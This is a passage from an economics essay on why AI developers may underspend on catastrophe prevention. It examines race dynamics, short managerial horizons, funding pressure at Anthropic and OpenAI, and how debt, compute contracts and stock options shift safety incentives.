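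The language models are poor stand-ins for AI companies because their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the company's executive. Changing that description from the most cautious to the most risk-tolerant raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A real company's attitude to risk comes from its owners, managers, customers and lenders, none of whom appear in the game.

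It's also unclear how well such models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time. But it correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time, and expected earnings only 17 percent. Larger models may do better, but we can't conclude that from a plausible sequence of moves.

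The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players, in which GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively. Armstrong and colleagues' model usually predicts more danger with more competitors, but these rates did not rise steadily. Adding players also changed the payments in each round, so this is not a clean test of the prediction.

### Scientists who race to publish

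The best field evidence for the race account comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on objective measures of quality. A scientist who spends longer on a protein gets a more accurate structure but may lose the credit to a faster team.

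Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein was by predicting its future citations from facts that scientists knew before they started work, such as how many papers already discussed it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of this measure were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be the subject of a race than proteins at the 10th. Scientists also finished their work on them more than two months sooner, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

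Promising proteins might be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded to map a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have less reason to race, but difficult proteins should be just as hard for them. They spent more time on promising proteins than on others, but the quality of their structures still fell somewhat, which suggests that difficulty explains part of the original result. After subtracting that part, Hill and Stein estimate that competition cut the time spent by more than four months, or about 20 percent, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

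Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They told some to imagine a project that a rival was almost certainly working on too, and others to imagine one that almost certainly had no rival. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. But the two groups' plans for checks, such as repeating the main experiments, differed by only 3.4 percent on average. These scientists apparently expected to save most of the time in other ways. Researchers in most of the other fields they surveyed gave similar answers.

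These percentages give a rough idea of how large the effect could be in the running example. If competition made a developer worth $1 trillion cut its safety spending by 20 percent, as it cut the biologists' time, spending would fall from $4.6 billion to $3.7 billion, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 0.2 percent to about 0.3 percent. A cut of about a third, as in the survey, would raise the chance to about 0.4 percent. That would about double the risk, whereas the developer's limited assets raise it twentyfold, from 0.01 to 0.2 percent. Nobody knows whether safety budgets respond to competition the way research schedules do.

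AI developers have much more at stake than structural biologists. According to an article quoted by iSchools, the second team to solve a protein's structure is nearly 20 percent less likely to publish in a top journal, and scientists overestimate both how likely they are to lose and how much losing would hurt them. AI companies are racing for hundreds of billions of dollars, which gives them a much stronger reason to hurry. But they also have a stronger reason to be careful, because a developer that causes a catastrophe faces ruin, while a biologist who produces a mediocre structure does not.

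Scientists rushed even though anyone could look up the quality of their work. This gives us less reason to hope that customers will reward safe developers once they can see which models are safe, because visible quality helps only if the people giving the rewards care more about it than about who was first. The number of rivals may also matter, since the few leading AI developers know each other well and can respond to what the others do, whereas a biologist often doesn't know whether a competitor exists.

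In biology, other researchers later solved many of the same proteins again, which closed about 75 percent of the gap in quality. A better structure usually requires a completely new experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion from 1971 onward. AI developers can often fix an ordinary fault after release for much less, but nobody can repair a catastrophe this way.

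Hill and Stein also mention AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which some volunteers accidentally received half a dose, probably because of extreme time pressure. The mistake made other scientists trust the results less. But people were dying, so the company had a good reason to hurry regardless of its rivals. We can't tell from one accident how much of the hurry came from that reason and how much from the wish to be first. Even a developer that cared only about society would sometimes accept more mistakes to get a valuable product out sooner.

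### Nuclear reactors that had to compete

Competition seems to have improved safety in American nuclear power. Starting in the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which had to sell electricity in competitive markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales and that the reactors also produced more electricity.

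Hausman explains in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014) that managers in a competitive market have an interest in avoiding safety incidents, because a reactor that has shut down has no electricity to sell. Davis and Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* that deregulation and consolidation were associated with a 10 percent rise in operating efficiency, mostly because reactors had fewer and shorter outages. They value the gain at about $2.5 billion a year.

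Competition may not explain all of the improvement in safety. The sales also concentrated the industry, and three companies came to control more than a third of its capacity. A company with many reactors can apply what it learns at one to the others, which would improve safety even without competition.

In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai dispute the size of the improvement. They corrected what they considered errors in how researchers had used data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The improvement is therefore uncertain, but Lei and Tsai don't claim that competition made reactors less safe, which critics of the sales had predicted.

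This is a different kind of competition from the one in the race models. A power company doesn't win a prize by running its reactor a month before its rivals, and it loses money as soon as a fault stops production. AI developers face similar losses when a fault takes their service offline or immediately annoys customers, and competition could well make them more careful about such faults. But a reactor's owner bears much of the cost of an emergency shutdown, while most of the cost of a meltdown would fall on other people. Fewer shutdowns are only indirect evidence about meltdowns, just as a reliable chatbot is only indirect evidence that its developer has done enough to prevent a catastrophe.

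The incentive to run a reactor safely also depends on future revenue, and an owner who expects to close a reactor soon has less of it to protect. Hausman's summary for LSE (2014) notes that America's reactors were getting old and that some might struggle to stay profitable. Nuclear operators also answer to a safety regulator that can keep an unsafe reactor closed, so we can't tell from the reactor sales how operators would have behaved if competition had been the only check on them.

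## The short-horizon account: cash needs, funding rounds and executive tenure

The executives of an AI developer have less to lose from a catastrophe if they expect to leave or sell shares before one would happen, just as a reactor's owner has less to lose from an accident if the reactor will soon close. The developer may then spend less on safety than would be best even for its own shareholders.

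In the running example, a catastrophe would wipe out the developer's $1 trillion. Suppose the catastrophe would come in five years, and the chief executive marks the loss down by 20 percent for each year of waiting. About half of this is ordinary discounting, and the rest is an 11 percent chance each year of leaving the company. The executive therefore counts the loss at 0.8^5, or 0.33, of its size. The executive will spend 2 ln(0.02 × 1,000 × 0.33 / 2), or $2.4 billion, on safety instead of $4.6 billion, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

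If society discounted losses by 3 percent a year, the social optimum would fall only slightly, from $10.6 billion to $10.3 billion. The developer's spending depends much more on the developer's own discount rate, as the table shows.

| Years until the catastrophe | Safety spending at a 10% yearly markdown ($ billion) | At 20% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
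| 5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

### Why patient owners can end up with impatient managers

Many economists doubt that executives who care about the share price would neglect the future. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* gives the standard reason, which is that shareholders don't need to wait for an investment to pay off because the share price rises as soon as other people expect the payoff. A chief executive who plans to sell shares next year would therefore still want to prevent a catastrophe five years away, since buyers would pay more for a safer company.

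This works only if buyers can tell that the company is safer. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein 1989) models the case where they can't, even though they are perfectly rational. Part of a company's earnings is lasting and part is temporary, but investors see only the total and use it to predict future earnings. Managers can raise this year's earnings by skipping worthwhile investments, which lowers next year's earnings by more than the gain. Investors can't see how much investment managers have skipped.

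Each year managers sell a fraction π of their shares at the market price and keep the rest. Let r be the discount rate, and let α be the amount by which investors raise their forecast of yearly earnings when they see an extra dollar today. Managers go on skipping investments until one more dollar of earnings today costs the company this many dollars next year:

[(1 + r) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα / r]

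If managers never sell, π is zero and the formula gives 1 + r, which is best for shareholders. Suppose instead that r is 10 percent, managers sell a tenth of their shares, and investors raise their yearly forecast by 30 cents for each extra dollar the company shows today. An extra 30 cents a year forever is worth $3, so each extra dollar shown raises the company's market value by $3, and the managers collect a tenth of that. The formula now gives $1.59. These managers would turn down an investment that returned 50 percent in a year, although their shareholders would want anything that returned more than 10 percent.

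Investors know that managers pad their earnings, so they subtract the padding they expect and value the company correctly on average. But if a manager stopped, reported earnings would fall, and investors would still subtract the usual amount and conclude that the business was in trouble. Everyone would be better off if managers could prove they had stopped. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma.

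Michael Jensen, who defended the efficient-market view, pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments. He took this as evidence that managers have no reason to underinvest. Stein replied that if managers approve only projects with unusually high returns, each approval is especially good news, so share prices would rise even if managers were investing too little.

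Safety spending is easy for managers under this kind of pressure to cut. Its cost lowers this quarter's earnings, while its benefit is a loss that doesn't happen, and investors can't tell whether a developer that has avoided a catastrophe was careful or lucky. In Stein's account, managers are most likely to cut investments that outsiders can't distinguish from ordinary running costs. Investors can see a new data centre much more easily than a month that engineers spend looking for dangerous behavior in a model.

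Publishing the safety budget would help in the model, because investors could then see why earnings were lower. Stein's example of Analog Devices, a semiconductor company, suggests that disclosure may not be enough. Analog invested in small technology firms whose losses didn't count against its own profits until an accounting change in 1985. It then reported those losses as a separate expense that investors could identify. Its yearly investment in such firms still fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its in-house research kept growing. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one company and the investments may have become less attractive for other reasons.

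### What AI developers have to show investors

Stein expected start-ups to feel less of this pressure. If a company's future depends on products it hasn't developed yet, investors can learn little from its current earnings, so α is close to zero. In the example above, this lowers the cost that managers will accept for an extra dollar today from $1.59 to $1.22. Stein quotes a joke among analysts of technology start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." Anthropic reported its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, for the second quarter of 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

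Companies can also show investors results other than earnings. Aghion and Stein (2008) study companies that choose between pursuing growth and profit margins depending on which the stock market emphasizes. In AI, investors have mostly rewarded growth. When Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $47 billion, and it launched a new model, Claude Opus 4.8, alongside the announcement. ABC Money's *Anthropic IPO Filing Edges Closer as $965bn AI Giant Submits S-1 Draft* (2026) quotes two of the lead investors, who praised the model's progress and its adoption by large companies but didn't mention safety in those remarks. They may have looked into safety privately, but executives learn what is expected of them partly from what investors praise.

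Anthropic has also had to impress investors more and more often. Its first three funding rounds, from May 2021 to May 2023, were about a year apart. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026) is the source for the later private rounds in the table, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* is the source for the stock listing figures.

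| Date | Amount raised ($ billion) | Valuation ($ billion) | Approximate stake sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 3.5 | 61.5 | 6% |
| September 2025 | 13 | 183 | 7% |
| February 2026 | 30 | 380 | 8% |
| May 2026 | 65 | 965 | 7% |
| November 2026 | 81.3 | 1,500 | 5% |

In 2026 alone, Anthropic sold roughly a fifth of the company to investors. Stein lists the need to issue new shares as one reason for a high π, the weight placed on the current share price, because a company that must soon sell shares cares about their price whether or not its managers are selling their own.

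A bad quarter just before a share sale is expensive for a company's existing owners. In October 2026, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week of its disclosing some financial details, according to bdnews24's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). AI shares were already falling, so the disclosures may explain only part of the drop. Anthropic received about $79 billion from the listing, and its existing owners gave up about 5 percent of the company instead of the 4 percent it would have taken at the higher valuation. The difference was worth about $20 billion, nearly twice the socially optimal safety budget in the running example.

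OpenAI also filed confidentially to go public in June 2026, and bdnews24 expects it to list by early 2027. SpaceX had already listed that month, and analysts at Wedbush Securities described the three companies' plans as a race to go public. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in September that his company would not list that year, citing concerns about AI safety. If safety was the real reason, the decision is evidence against the short-horizon account, although share prices were also volatile and other companies were delaying their listings.

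Google DeepMind doesn't have to raise money this way, because it belongs to Alphabet. Stein's model suggests that a parent's cash helps a research unit plan further ahead. But investors learn a lot from a mature business's current earnings, so its managers may take money from the research unit to protect those earnings.

### Plenty of cash and even larger commitments

Anthropic wasn't short of money when it listed. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion of it in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's commentary on the prospectus. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts its 2025 operating loss at more than $8 billion, but the business generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. Most of the $80.7 billion net loss for those six months was an accounting charge for the increased value of financing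 that could convert into shares.

The pressure comes from Anthropic's purchase commitments. The Wall Street Journal put its cloud computing agreements at about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Kahawatungu's total for the contracts named in the filing is about $637 billion, and thezvi puts all the commitments at about $800 billion. Even the lowest figure is $45 billion to $64 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*.

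Anthropic therefore needs to keep its revenue high or keep investors willing to provide more money. According to its prospectus, it may need new financing "sooner than expected". If it held back a new model for three months of testing, it would still owe at least $11 billion for those months' computing. It could recover some of that by using the computers to serve its older models, but some customers might leave for a rival with a better model.

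### Finance chiefs and workplace injuries

Many executives say they would sacrifice the future for the present. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed senior financial executives from 401 companies and found that 78 percent would give up some of their company's economic value to make its earnings smoother. Most of these executives considered this the right choice because they expected investors to overreact to a disappointing result. They were much less willing to adjust the accounts, even where the rules allowed it.

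Only about a tenth of the executives approached responded, and their answers may differ from what they do. Respondents also described most of the sacrifices as small or moderate, though these could still add up to a lot. *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), by the same researchers, concludes that companies destroyed more value by trying to hit earnings targets than well-known fraud cases did.

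The survey doesn't show that executives cut safety in particular. Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017) provides more direct evidence by comparing American companies' injury records with analysts' earnings forecasts. Companies that only just meet a forecast have probably worked hard to reach it, and their injury rates were about 12 percent higher than those at other companies, according to the two economists' CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). They linked the difference to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in spending on things like training and oversight. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives a range of 5 to 15 percent after controlling for other factors.

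The link was weaker where injuries cost the company more, such as in states with expensive workers' compensation or at companies with many government contracts, which they could lose over a poor safety record. It was also weaker in highly unionized industries. An earnings target seems to do less damage when managers face prompt penalties for harm. Such penalties are harder to arrange for an AI catastrophe, where there is no steady stream of smaller claims to remind managers of the risk.

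Companies also neglect safety when money is tight. Using injury data from 2002 to 2009, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that a typical (one standard deviation) increase in a company's debt relative to its assets was associated with 5.6 percent more injuries the following year. To better isolate cause and effect, they examined three events that changed some companies' cash flow but not others': a temporary tax cut on foreign profits, the financial crisis and large swings in the oil price. A typical increase in cash flow lowered injuries by an estimated 8 to 12 percent. The three events affected largely different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all the results.

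However, an earlier study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that its sample was small, that it didn't control for lasting differences between companies, and that companies can cut safety in ways that cause injuries without breaking any rule. Their arguments are reasonable, and *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) also finds that workplaces become more dangerous when lenders press a company to cut costs after it has broken the terms of a loan.

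*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) challenges this account more strongly. It finds that companies have fewer injuries when more financial analysts follow them. The difference is larger at companies with weak internal oversight, and managers discuss safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts are present. If stock market attention always made managers short-sighted, one would expect more injuries at companies with more analysts. A listed company faces both analysts' questions, which may make its managers more careful, and their targets, which may make them less careful. Anthropic had to disclose its risks to investors in its prospectus, and the disclosure took about 94 pages, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The company will also have to report its results every quarter.

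The effects in these studies are much smaller than the one in the running example, where a 20 percent markdown triples the risk. If a short horizon raised the chance of catastrophe by only 12 percent, the equivalent cut to a $4.6 billion safety budget would be about $0.2 billion. But companies pay for workplace injuries regularly and soon after they happen, so even impatient managers have some reason to prevent them. The injury studies probably understate the effect of short horizons on spending to prevent a danger that may be years away, though nobody has measured by how much.

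### Founders, near dangers and plentiful capital

Executives of AI companies differ from typical managers. Anthropic's seven co-founders started the company in 2021, and in late 2026 all seven still belonged to the group that holds its founders' votes. If each had independently had an 11 percent chance of leaving every year, the chance of all seven staying for five years would have been about 2 percent. Each owned more than 240 million shares and options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Founders who left without selling would still lose a fortune in a catastrophe. Without the chance of leaving, the yearly markdown in the example would be about 10 percent, and the developer would spend $3.6 billion on safety instead of $2.4 billion.

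The departure of staff who worry about safety may matter more than executive tenure. Gulf News notes that Anthropic's founders were OpenAI staff who left because they were worried about safety. When such people leave a company, fewer people remain to argue for spending that pays off late.

The founders' voting control protects them from a hostile takeover, another of Stein's reasons for a high π, but it doesn't remove the need to raise money for computing. A founder who expects to sell 5 percent of the company to investors in a few months will care about its valuation even if nobody can fire her.

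Short horizons also matter less if the danger is close. Altman has called even a 10 percent risk of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", so he apparently thinks a catastrophe could happen while he is still in charge. At a 20 percent markdown, the developer in the example spends $3.7 billion when the loss is two years away, not far below the $4.6 billion that patient owners would choose. Someone who expects catastrophe within a few years should therefore put less weight on the short-horizon account and more on the others. Short horizons would still matter for an executive preoccupied with the next funding round, because Anthropic's recent rounds have been much less than two years apart.

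Abundant capital relieves some of the pressure, as Cohn and Wardlaw's results would suggest. After its listing, Anthropic could have paid for the socially optimal safety spending in the example many times over. Dario Amodei said the listing had strengthened the company's finances and resolve. He promised to take as long as necessary to make its models safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure."

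However, investors tend to offer the most money when business is booming, and a boom makes it more expensive to stop and check for danger. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines during swings in world metal prices. Higher prices substantially increased injuries and violations of safety rules, apparently because every hour of lost production cost more. Mines that received extra cash without this reason to produce more had fewer injuries. Demand had a larger effect than cash in the mines, and AI developers have had both fast-growing demand and abundant capital.

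### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has tried to lengthen its horizon by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of its directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but the directors it chooses can influence how much weight the company gives to the long term.

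In Stein's terms, π is zero for the trustees, since they have no shares to sell. They also gain nothing from future profits, whereas founders who look further ahead care more about those profits and may therefore want even more to win the race. If the Trust only made Anthropic as patient as its most patient shareholders, spending in the running example would return from $2.4 billion to $4.6 billion, still $6 billion below the social optimum. To close more of the gap, Anthropic's directors would also have to count harm to outsiders. They can do so because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose board must balance shareholders' interests with those of the people the company affects. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that this could lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities.

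Outsiders know little about how the Trust works in practice. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) calls it opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions, while NDTV Profit describes only its power over the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that the Trust's governing agreement isn't public. In early October 2026, one of the Trust's four board seats was vacant, so the board was evenly split between the Trust's appointees and the other directors, and the chief executive could break ties.

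Appointments are the most visible part of the Trust's work. Its directors then were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell also make up the board's committee on safety and risk, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Later that month the Trust added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, as a trustee. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the stock listing to put more pressure on the arrangement.

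thezvi considers the Trust a sensible body for general oversight but not one focused on AI safety, and points out that the founders and employees can overrule it together. Even if they never do, its independence depends on people whose own terms are short. Trustees serve for one year at a time and the Trust itself elects them, so a trustee who wanted to hold back a profitable model against the wishes of the others could be gone before the next one was ready.

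## The financing account: payoffs that reward risk

Owners and managers who never plan to sell or leave may still want their company to take a bad gamble if lenders or suppliers would bear part of the loss. Their payoff is then convex, meaning it rises with success but stops falling once losses pass a certain point. They can therefore gain from more extreme outcomes even if the average outcome gets worse.

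### A gamble that pays shareholders and costs the company

Suppose a company owes $300 billion and can choose between two plans. The safe plan leaves it with $400 billion. The risky plan has a 20 percent chance of leaving it with $1,500 billion and an 80 percent chance of leaving it with $50 billion. Lenders get their money first and shareholders keep the rest.

| $ billion | Safe plan | Risky plan succeeds (20%) | Risky plan fails (80%) | Risky plan on average |
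|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | 400 | 1,500 | 50 | 340 |
| Lenders receive | 300 | 300 | 50 | 100 |
| Shareholders receive | 100 | 1,200 | 0 | 240 |

The risky plan is worth $60 billion less in total, but shareholders prefer it because their part of the value rises from $100 billion to $240 billion. If the plan fails, the company can't repay $250 billion of its debt, and limited liability protects shareholders from having to cover the shortfall.

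Jensen and Meckling (1976) treat shares in an indebted company as a call option, a right to buy something later at a fixed price. Shareholders can "buy" the company from its lenders by repaying the $300 billion, and they let the lenders have it if it's worth less than that. An option gains value when outcomes become more spread out, since its holder can always decline to buy. Jensen and Meckling compare this to playing poker with borrowed money. With S for the value of the shares, B for the debt and V for the whole company, the shareholders' gain from switching from plan 1 to plan 2 is

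S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂)

or 200 − 60 = 140 here. Shareholders gain from any gamble that takes more from lenders than it destroys.

Lenders know this. If they expect the risky plan, they'll lend only $100 billion (ignoring interest) in return for a promise to repay $300 billion. The owner then has $340 billion in total, but would have had $400 billion if the lenders had believed a promise to choose the safe plan. Jensen and Meckling conclude that the owner bears the cost of the temptation and should gladly accept loan conditions that remove it. If checking that the owner met those conditions cost $10 billion, the owner would still be $50 billion better off.

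But loan conditions can't protect lenders completely. Jensen and Meckling write that to do so, the conditions would have to be incredibly detailed and govern most of what the company does. A lender can easily forbid a dividend, but would find it much harder to specify in a loan agreement how thoroughly a developer must test a model that doesn't exist yet.

Eugene Fama and Merton Miller thought such conflicts were probably unimportant in practice, because investments that make a company more valuable usually make its debts safer too. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was an empirical question. Fama and Miller are probably right about a company that owes little compared with what it's worth.

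The financing problem is separate from the liability problem. A judgment-proof company ignores harm to strangers beyond what it can pay, but without debts it would still choose the plan worth $400 billion over the one worth $340 billion. Markets should correct some of the financing problem, because lenders can charge more or refuse to lend, but not the liability problem, because the future victims of a catastrophe can't negotiate with the developer.

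### How prior claims reduce safety spending

The developer in the running example is worth $1 trillion and has no debts. If $300 billion of that value belonged to lenders, a catastrophe would cost shareholders only $700 billion. Shareholders would then want to spend 2 ln(0.02 × 700 / 2), or $3.9 billion, on safety instead of $4.6 billion, because they would still pay for all of it while lenders got part of the benefit. Jensen and Meckling credit Stewart Myers with the general point that an indebted company may refuse worthwhile investments for this reason.

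| Prior claims on the $1 trillion ($ billion) | What shareholders can lose ($ billion) | Safety spending they want ($ billion) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.2% |
| 300 | 700 | 3.9 | 0.29% |
| 600 | 400 | 2.8 | 0.5% |
| 800 | 200 | 1.4 | 1% |
| 900 or more | 100 or less | 0 | 2% |

Stock options have the same effect. Suppose a chief executive owns no shares, only options to buy some at a price that values the company at $800 billion. The options are worth only a share of the company's value above that level, so a catastrophe costs the executive a share of $200 billion instead of a share of $1 trillion. This executive would want to spend $1.4 billion on safety, while one who held ordinary shares would want to spend $4.6 billion.

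A company can take commercial risks without neglecting safety. A developer that borrows to build a data centre is betting on future demand, but it can still test its models thoroughly. If the bet fails, however, the debt can weaken its shareholders' incentive to spend on safety. Suppose the developer's value falls to $350 billion while it owes $300 billion. Its shareholders have only $50 billion left to lose, so they would want to spend nothing on safety, whereas shareholders and lenders together would want to spend $2.5 billion.

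### Contracts, shares and prizes at AI developers

The largest fixed claims on AI developers come from long contracts for computing. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The final bill could be lower, because some of the agreements depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, 2026). But Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to thezvi. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

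These contracts aren't quite debts, because Anthropic gets computing in return. If it could resell all the capacity at the contract price, they would cost it nothing. But it would most need to resell after demand for AI had collapsed, when capacity would be cheap. If it recovered two thirds of the price, the remaining third would amount to a debt of about $300 billion, as in the opening example.

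Some suppliers own shares but would still lose from a bad gamble. Google and Amazon each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing price, or at least 9 percent of the company. Each is also due about 12 percent of the committed payments. If Anthropic faced the choice in the opening example, a 9 percent shareholder would gain about $13 billion from the risky plan, while a creditor owed 12 percent of the debt would lose about $25 billion. The two companies should therefore prefer caution, but thezvi notes that their shares carry no votes.

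Anthropic also has some ordinary debt. Its bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei told CNBC he hoped to reach investment grade and to use debt in the future. A company that wants cheaper loans has a reason to avoid extreme risks. Lenders also have a reason to want safety, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would, as thezvi notes, make both the bonds and the shares worthless.

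Preferred shares can give investors their money back before founders and staff with ordinary shares get anything. Jensen and Meckling compare them to a debt whose holder can't force the company into bankruptcy. This priority matters most at a startup worth little more than it has raised. By June 2026, Anthropic had raised only about an eighth of its value at listing, so the priority could cover only a small part of the company's value.

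Convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares, weaken the incentive to take excessive risks because their holders share in any success. Amazon put $8 billion into such notes between 2023 and 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Venture capital funds also push startups toward risk, because the funds depend on a few enormous successes. Suppose a startup can choose between a plan with a 50 percent chance of tripling its investors' money and one with a 5 percent chance of multiplying it by 40, and either plan returns nothing if it fails. A founder with everything in one company would probably choose the first plan, which returns 1.5 times the money on average. A fund with a hundred such investments would choose the second, which returns twice the money.

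Here the fund accepts more risk to get a higher average payoff, so unlike the shareholders in the opening example, it isn't destroying value. The fund's managers may have a stronger incentive to take risks, because they commonly take a fifth of the profits and bear none of the losses. If a $10 billion fund could turn its money into $12 billion for certain, its managers would earn $0.4 billion. They would earn $1.3 billion on average from a one-in-three chance of $30 billion, even though that gamble would leave the fund with only $10 billion on average.

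A winner-take-all market rewards gambling even at a company with no debts or outside investors. Suppose a developer's usual approach is certain to produce the second-best model, which wins none of the $600 billion prize from the earlier contest. An untested training method has a 30 percent chance of producing the best model and otherwise produces a much worse one. The gamble is worth an expected $180 billion to this developer even if it makes the model worse on average, while a developer with a safe lead would refuse it.

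Debt, compute contracts and options reduce the loss L that the decision-maker counts. A winner-take-all market raises c, the full cost of a dollar of safety spending. A venture fund that spreads its money over many companies still counts as much of the loss on each dollar it owns as any other shareholder, because its shares would also be worth nothing after a catastrophe. Venture money mostly encourages commercial risk, such as rapid hiring and huge data centres. It reduces safety spending when the extreme success the fund needs depends on releasing a model first.

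### Stock options and product recalls

Product recalls provide evidence that option-like pay can affect safety. In *Throwing caution to the wind*, Wowak, Mannor and Wowak (2015) studied companies in two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely. They compared the share of each chief executive's pay that consisted of options over two years with later recalls. Companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in options were more likely to have a recall, and had more of them. Raising options from 25 to 75 percent of pay was associated with a 35 percent higher probability of a recall, according to an article quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016).

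If options raised the chance of catastrophe by 35 percent in the running example, the effect would be equivalent to cutting the $4.6 billion safety budget by $0.6 billion. That is much less than the $3.2 billion cut that the formula gives for an executive who owns only options. Real executives also have salaries, shares and reputations to protect. In a university article about the study, Gilroy (2015) explains that boards grant options because executives tend to be too cautious. Shareholders therefore intended some extra risk, and the recalls may be a side effect.

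The link between options and recalls may not be causal. Boards may grant more options when they want a company to launch many new products, and such a company would probably have more recalls under any pay scheme. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of carelessness, since a careless company might leave a faulty product on sale.

Wowak and colleagues found a weaker link for founders and longer-serving chief executives. That should make options less of a concern at Anthropic and OpenAI, whose chief executives are both co-founders. Restricted stock should also encourage less risk-taking than options, because its owner loses money when the share price falls.

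### OpenAI's profit caps

OpenAI once limited how much its investors could gain from an extreme success. When it created a for-profit company in March 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) expected the multiple to be lower in later rounds. It negotiated each cap separately and didn't disclose Microsoft's, according to Fortune (2019). Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in single digits, apparently for new investors, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. OpenAI reportedly also arranged for the caps to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025.

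A cap of 100 times the investment probably did little to discourage gambling. Suppose the shareholders in the opening example had invested $50 billion. They could keep up to $5 trillion under that cap, so they would still choose the risky plan. Under a cap of eight times, they could keep at most $400 billion. The risky plan would give them $80 billion on average, so they would prefer the $100 billion from the safe plan.

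However, the nonprofit would get nothing from the safe plan and $160 billion on average from the risky one. The cap therefore moves the convex payoff from the investors to the nonprofit. OpenAI relied on its rules to stop the nonprofit's board from choosing the risky plan for the money. Only a minority of board members could own a stake in the company, and only members without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

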